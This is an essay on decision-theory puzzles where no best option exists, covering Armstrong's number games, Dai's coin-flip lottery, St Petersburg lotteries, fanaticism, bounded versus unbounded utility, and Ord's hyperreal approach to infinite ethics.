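For the first kind of case, the economist Amartya Sen recommends choosing any option that is not strictly worse than another. Jitendranath rejects this advice, but argues that an agent whose preferences form a circle may treat the options in it as equally good and pick any of them. Neither proposal helps in the number game, because the agent can compare every pair of numbers, each number is strictly worse than another, and the preferences never form a circle.

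### Nearly the best

Bounded utility doesn't guarantee a best option either, but it can limit how much the agent loses by stopping. In the 1 − r game, naming r = 0.001 yields 0.999. Other choices would yield more, but always by less than 0.001. A commenter on *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* pointed out that whenever utility is bounded, the agent can pick a tiny amount and ensure it never gives up more than that. This follows from the definition of a supremum. Another commenter proposed naming 1 divided by an absurdly large Busy Beaver number, collecting the payoff and moving on with life.

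The agent still has to decide how close to the upper bound is close enough, but it now loses very little utility by choosing arbitrarily. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly suggest that a person choosing a lifespan should pick a large number if their utility is bounded. If utility keeps growing in proportion to the length of life, they say, even this vague advice is available only relative to an arbitrary threshold. The number game has no ceiling either, so an agent who names a trillion gives up another trillion, and a trillion times that.

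Even with finitely many utility levels, there may be no best option when outcomes depend on chance. The agent who names n and faces Hell with probability 1/n has only two possible utility levels, yet its expected utility of 1 − 2/n has no maximum. It can still get close to 1 by naming 2,000, which gives 0.999, so again no other choice would add as much as 0.001.

One participant in the discussion objected that an agent with finitely many levels would eventually stop caring about the difference between two tiny risks of Hell. The reply was that such indifference requires finitely many levels of *expected* utility, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions on preferences from which expected utility theory is usually derived.

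Suppose a machine rounds expected utilities to three decimal places. Every n above 4,000 then scores 1.000, so the machine has infinitely many best options. But it is indifferent between a one-in-5,000 risk of Hell and a one-in-a-billion risk, even though it prefers Heaven to Hell. Similarly, the 32-bit program has a best option because it can't register any improvement beyond its largest number.

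The reader who called the bounded and unbounded puzzles equivalent relied on a rescaling that isn't a valid operation on utilities, because it multiplies different options by different amounts. If it were valid, the difference between the puzzles would disappear. The reader sets r = 1/s and multiplies the payoff 1 − r by s/(1 − r) to get s. This multiplier is 4 when s = 2 and 5⅓ when s = 4. When s = 1, the bounded payoff is 0, and no multiplier can turn that into 1.

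For example, suppose the agent can choose between s = 2 for certain and a fair coin toss that gives s = 1 or s = 4.

| Outcome | Utility in the number game | Utility in the bounded game |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s = 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| s = 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Even chance of s = 1 or s = 4 | 2.5 | 0.375 |

The agent in the number game should take the gamble, since 2.5 is more than 2, but the agent in the bounded game should refuse it, since 0.375 is less than 0.5. The two agents rank the certain outcomes identically but have different preferences over gambles.

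The gap widens as the stakes rise. Suppose each agent already has s = 1,000. The bounded agent, whose utility is then 0.999, will never accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling to s = 1, whatever the prize for winning. The other agent will accept a 999-in-1,000 chance of the same fall for a 1-in-1,000 chance of s = 1,000,000, because the gamble's expected value is slightly more than 1,000.

The meaning of "within 0.001 of the top" depends on these attitudes to risk. If the agent never had to weigh chances, either set of numbers would describe its preferences equally well, and there would be no fact about how near r = 0.001 comes to the best. For an agent who does weigh chances, giving up 0.001 is as bad as accepting a one-in-a-thousand risk of getting an outcome worth 0 instead of one worth 1.

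### Does the bounded puzzle matter?

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, dismissed the 1 − r game as unlike any real problem. Dai saw the other two puzzles as instances of the well-known trouble with unbounded utility, and worried that stories about Omega distract from problems that need solving. Armstrong replied with the example of a machine that makes one paperclip and then switches itself off. Armstrong thinks the 1 − r game, in which utility is bounded, is probably the most relevant of the three puzzles.

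Suppose there is initially a one-in-ten chance that the machine has failed to make the paperclip, and each check, with a repair if necessary, halves that chance. The machine's expected utility is 0.9 if it switches off at once, 0.95 after one check and 0.975 after two. Another check always raises the expected utility, but a machine that checks forever never switches off and gets 0. This is the same pattern as in the Heaven and Hell puzzle, with payoffs that never exceed 1.

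Dai saw no reason to build such a machine, and pointed out that the problem goes away if the machine doesn't have to switch off. That is correct, because checking for ever then becomes the best option. Another commenter suggested that a designer might naively add the requirement as a safety measure, so that the machine does its job and then nothing else. Armstrong added that such a utility function could also arise indirectly.

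If each check used up some utility, the machine would have a best place to stop. At 0.001 units per check, the sixth would still be worth making, since it adds about 0.0016, but the seventh would add only about 0.0008. This supports Dai, since real checks use time and electricity. But these affect the machine's choice only if its utility function includes them, and the utility function of Armstrong's machine counts only the paperclip and the switch. If a designer forgets to include electricity, the effect is the same as Omega's refund.

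## What changes when the agent can choose a lottery?

Wei Dai's main objection to *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* was that the agent in the number game could use coin flips to determine its number instead of naming one outright. The agent writes 1 on a piece of paper, adds a 0 each time the coin lands heads, and hands the paper to Omega the first time it lands tails. If the agent runs out of space, Omega supplies more paper.

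The agent can choose a lottery that names 1 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/8 and so on. These outcomes add 0.5, 2.5 and 12.5 to the expected number. The chance halves each time while the number grows tenfold, so each contribution is five times the one before. The expected number is therefore infinite, although the agent always names a finite number and names 10 or less three times out of four.

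Armstrong at first doubted that a limited agent could do this, and cited a theorem that bounds the numbers certain always-halting machines can compute. Dai replied that the procedure doesn't always halt in the theorem's sense, because the coin could land heads forever. But it does halt with probability 1. Armstrong accepted this.

Whether an agent with limited memory can use the trick depends on how fast the prizes grow. In the Heaven and Hell puzzle, each extra day adds only 1. If an agent has k internal states, no outside memory and the same offer every evening, and is certain to leave eventually, its expectation is finite. From every state, it has at least some fixed chance q of leaving within the next k evenings, so it stays at most k/q evenings on average. To get an infinite expectation, it would have to pick a number of days by Dai's method and count them, which takes unlimited paper.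 In the number game a few states are enough, because each extra zero takes one step and multiplies the prize by ten.

If no expected utility can exceed infinity, no option beats Dai's strategy, but countless others tie with it, such as adding three zeros for each head. Dai also argued that if there is any chance that some Omega will one day hand out a random prize of this kind unasked, even an agent who does nothing already has infinite expected utility.

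### Breaking the tie

Armstrong replied that the agent should flip the coin as Dai suggests and then add 1 to the result. The agent then gets one more unit than under Dai's strategy, however the coin lands, so the new strategy dominates the old one. Adding another 1 would improve it again, so the agent faces an unmaximisable choice among lotteries.

Dai asked for a mathematical definition of "better" that works when both expectations are infinite. Armstrong suggested that lottery X is better than lottery Y if the expectation of X − Y is positive. When X is Dai's lottery plus 1 and Y is Dai's lottery, the difference is always 1, so X is better. The same test handles the unasked-for gift, because the agent receives the gift whatever it does and the gift cancels out of the difference.

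Armstrong's test doesn't rank two lotteries when the expected difference between them isn't well defined. He sketched a way to extend the ranking to such pairs. He started with the lotteries that are worth the same as some fixed amount, assumed that the value of a sum of these lotteries is the sum of their values, and likewise for multiples, and then gave some of the remaining lotteries a value of zero. Another participant saw no reason to grant the assumption about sums. Armstrong replied that it held "by fiat or assumption", and that the scheme needed a rethink.

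Armstrong assumed that the values of lotteries add up, but an agent can't value lotteries this way and also treat those with identical odds as equally good. Let lottery Z pay 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and toss a separate fair coin. On heads, X pays 2 and Y pays twice what Z pays. On tails, X pays twice what Z pays and Y pays 2. X and Y each have the same chance of each prize as Z, so it is natural to value all three equally. But X + Y always comes to 2Z + 2, so if the values also add up, the extra 2 is worth nothing. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) cites a general result of this kind by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane.

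*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes Relative Expectation Theory, which Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008. Its strengthened form is a more developed version of Armstrong's test that keeps the rule about identical odds. It compares two lotteries by matching worst outcome with worst, median with median, and so on up the scale, and then averaging the differences. Under this method, X, Y and Z are equal, and Dai's lottery plus 1 beats Dai's lottery by 1.

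Relative Expectation Theory has gaps too. The Pasadena game pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on with alternating signs. Its expected value is the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which can add up to any total depending on the order of the terms. The theory can compare this game with the same game plus 1, but not with a guaranteed payoff of 0.

Wilkinson considers an argument, much like Dai's about the unasked-for gift, that the expected value of every present option is undefined if there is any chance that someone will some day play a Pasadena game for moral stakes. Wilkinson doubts this argument, since it may be overconfident to rule out an outcome but not to rule out a particular probability distribution over outcomes. But a different argument in the paper leads to the same difficulty, and Relative Expectation Theory then can't evaluate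 anything that changes the chance of human extinction. Wilkinson prefers a theory in which we trim equal slices from the top and bottom of a distribution, calculate the expected value of what remains, and take the limit as the slices shrink.

### A duel of integers

Twelve days after his original post, Armstrong offered a simpler case in *Higher than the most high*. Omega asks the agent and a Mrs X to each privately name an integer. Whoever names the higher one gets 1 unit of utility, and the other gets nothing. The usual refund applies. The first player to answer gets the unit at once but may lose it when the other answers, so a player who never answers can't win.

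If the agent uses Dai's coin, the expected size of its number is infinite, but this does little to help it win. If Mrs X names two million, the agent wins only if the coin starts with seven heads in a row, which happens on average once in 128 games.

The duel is close to a game that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) calls Wald's game the largest integer game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player could improve on by changing only their own, and Wald's game doesn't have even an approximate one. Whatever lottery Mrs X uses, some number is so large that she will reach it less than once in a thousand games, and by naming it the agent wins at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Mrs X can do the same to the agent, so in even an approximate equilibrium both would have to win nearly every game, which is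 impossible.

Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use a looser kind of probability. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means the chance that a lottery names some integer is the sum of its chances of naming 1, 2, 3 and so on. The looser kind only has to add up across finitely many cases, so a strategy can give each integer probability 0 and still be certain to name one. But no agent can carry out such a strategy by flipping coins, because any coin-flipping procedure that finishes with probability 1 gives at least one integer a positive chance.

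### Small chances of enormous prizes

Leong's *The Number Choosing Game* also includes a game in which the player starts with 100 units of utility and may flip a coin as often as they like. Each head triples their total, and a tail reduces it to zero. A flip multiplies the expected value by 1.5, so one more flip is always better by that measure.

| Flips | Chance of keeping anything | Total if every flip lands heads | Expected value |
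|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 300 | 150 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 5,904,900 | about 5,767 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10³⁰ | about 5 × 10⁴⁹ | about 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| no end | 0 | none | 0 |

This game has the same structure as the Heaven and Hell puzzle, but the player, unlike the person in Hell, has a reason to stop early. After a hundred flips the player will almost certainly have nothing, and only an astronomically large prize makes up for this in the calculation.

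Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) leads the reader to it in small steps. The reader begins with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10 to the power of 10,000,000,000 years, and will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, Omega will multiply the chance of survival by 0.999999 and replace the lifespan L with 10ᴸ. This seems a bargain even for someone whose utility grows only with the logarithm of their lifespan. Omega then makes a similar offer for free.

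After about 2.3 billion acceptances, the reader has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of living for a number of years written as a power tower of about 2.3 billion tens, and will otherwise be dead in an hour. Omega now offers to restore the original gamble for another penny, so a reader who accepts will have paid two pennies in total and be back where they started.

Someone with unbounded utility can avoid this embarrassment by keeping the final gamble. Yudkowsky credits Dai with the underlying point that if utility in lifespan is unbounded, a long enough life is worth any reduction in the chance of getting it. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must refuse some offer along the way, and Yudkowsky admits he is confused about which one.

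An agent with bounded utility eventually refuses an offer. Suppose that death within the hour is worth 0 and the original lifespan is worth half the upper bound. The original gamble is then worth 0.4 of the bound, and no gamble with less than a 40 per cent chance of survival can match it, so the agent stops accepting offers before its chance falls that low. When it refuses, it gives up an exponentially longer life to avoid cutting its chance of survival by one part in a million.

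### Does rationality require bounded utility?

Two comments on Armstrong's post present the formal case against unbounded utility. One notes that an agent with unbounded utility can always find outcomes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and that a lottery giving them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on (a St Petersburg lottery) has infinite expected utility even though every prize is finite. This conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of continuity. The axiom implies that a small enough chance of the lottery is worse than, say, a certain 10 units, but even a one-in-a-billion chance of it has infinite expected utility.

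The other comment is about Leonard Savage's axioms, which are used to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. Any agent that satisfies them has a bounded utility function.

Russell and Isaacs show how such a lottery can make an agent lose money. Lin, who values each extra dollar equally, holds a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger across town offers her another ticket, B, plus $100 in exchange for A. B has the same odds as A but depends on different coins. The ride there and back costs $50, so the trade looks worthwhile. On the stranger's doorstep, Lin learns that B has paid $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without trading, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, and could have foreseen this before she set out.

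Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to a question, it is at least as good overall, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Savage's version covers only questions with finitely many possible answers, but Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it support the infinite version equally well. People who violate either principle can choose dominated plans, pay to avoid information, and ignore advice from a friend who shares their goals and knows more.

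Russell and Isaacs point out that Lin had a better choice, because staying at home dominates her wasted trip and nothing dominates staying at home. This answers the possible objection that, because every option in the number game is dominated, choosing a dominated option is no fault in infinite cases.

Their principle rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last. It doesn't quite require bounded utility, because it allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. For example, someone may prefer any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park. But like bounded utility, the principle allows the 1 − r game, so it doesn't guarantee that every choice has a best option.

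Bounding utility also has unattractive consequences. If saving a million people takes an agent halfway to its upper bound, it will prefer saving them for certain to a 49 per cent chance of saving any larger number, even every person in a million galaxies. Russell and Isaacs quote Vann McGee's objection that, with bounded utility, there must be some future date for which one should trade a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today. They also discuss Methuselah, an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance above zero of a longer life, provided the extra life is long enough. They find Methuselah's preferences reasonable, although such preferences lead to the same trouble as Lin's.

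Intuitions about large numbers are poor evidence on either side. Russell and Isaacs mention an experiment in which people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000. Russell and Isaacs end undecided, with strong arguments for their principle but difficulty accepting its consequences.

### Infinities of different sizes

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) argues that bounding utility is a premature response to a technical problem. The usual number system has a single positive infinity, so all lotteries with infinite expectations tie. Ord replaces it with the hyperreal numbers, in which infinite quantities can differ by 1 or by a factor of 2.

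Each hyperreal is represented by an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω, and 2, 3, 4, … represents ω + 1, which is larger. If two sequences keep overtaking each other, a rule called an ultrafilter determines which is larger by specifying which sets of positions decide the comparison. Many ultrafilters are possible, and nobody can write one out in full.

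To value a St Petersburg lottery that pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, Ord adds up the contributions of all prizes no larger than 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Each prize contributes 1, so the totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …. This sequence represents the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. The same method gives Dai's lottery a far larger value, on the order of ω to the power 0.7. (This value and the comparison in the next paragraph are new calculations, not Ord's.)

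The method less clearly supports Armstrong's advice to add 1. If every St Petersburg prize goes up by 1, the prizes become 3, 5, 9 and so on. Up to a limit of 9, the improved lottery has a total of 3.875 and the original has 3. But up to a limit of 8, the improved lottery's total is only 2.75, because the limit excludes its third prize, so the original is ahead. The original is also ahead at 16, 32 and every later power of 2, so which lottery is better depends on the ultrafilter. Ord acknowledges a similar problem with doubling every prize, and suggests adding up the outcomes by probability, from worst to best, instead of by size. With that change, adding 1 always helps.

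Ord's theory doesn't remove Lin's difficulty. He accepts that someone who swaps a certain outcome of infinite value for a St Petersburg ticket of equal value is sure to regret it, because the ticket will yield only a finite amount. His best guess is that we should give up the principle that a lottery can't be worth more than all its possible outcomes. His theory also lacks the continuity axiom, and a reader of his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Evaluating the infinite*, asked why anyone should still calculate expected utilities without it. Ord expected some version of the usual justification to still hold, but hadn't worked one out.

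The theory also doesn't prevent fanaticism, because any ordinary positive chance of an infinite good is better than any finite good. Ord suspects the remedy is to limit what morality demands, so that people are sometimes allowed to choose a worse option.

### How infinite ethics differs

Ord's theory also applies to infinite ethics, which asks how to compare worlds that contain infinite value. Bostrom (2011) explains in *Infinite ethics* that adding a finite good to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged in standard arithmetic, so it can seem that nothing anyone does makes the world better or worse. Joe Carlsmith writes in *On infinite ethics* (2022) that the hard problem is valuing different infinite outcomes, and especially lotteries over them.

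The number game and the 1 − r game don't have this problem. Every outcome is finite, and the agent can tell which of any two is better. The Heaven and Hell puzzle does have one infinite outcome, but it is plainly the worst.

Ord's theory has been well received as a contribution to infinite ethics. In *A personal update on infinite ethics* (2026), Schmied credits it with removing the worry that finite acts make no difference, but notes that a world's value may change if one rearranges infinitely many of its parts or starts adding them up from a different place. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (August 2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who thinks the theory solves some problems and creates others, including the choice of an ultrafilter.

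One of Schmied's readers illustrated the trouble with order by comparing a future whose successive periods are worth 1, −1, 2, −2, … with one whose periods are worth −1, 1, −2, 2, …. Both futures can be delayed by adding one empty period at the start. Depending on the ultrafilter, either the original pair is exactly equal and the delayed pair differs infinitely, or the reverse. Adding the same empty period to both futures shouldn't make an infinite difference to how they compare.

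Some of these methods apply to Armstrong's puzzles. The overtaking criterion from economics ranks one future above another if the first future's running total is higher from some date onwards. In the Heaven and Hell puzzle, it gives the same ranking as Arntzenius and colleagues without assigning −∞ to anything, but there is still no best day to leave. With hyperreal numbers, endless Hell would have a value of −ω. A one-in-a-trillion risk of that is worse than refusing the first deal, so Armstrong's cautious agent would still refuse the deal.

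Ord says the theory isn't meant to solve paradoxes about infinitely many options, and in one respect it makes them harder to avoid. With a single infinity, Dai's coin strategy is tied for best. Once infinite values can differ, the agent can improve on it by adding 1, and if Omega let the agent name ω, then ω + 1 would be better.
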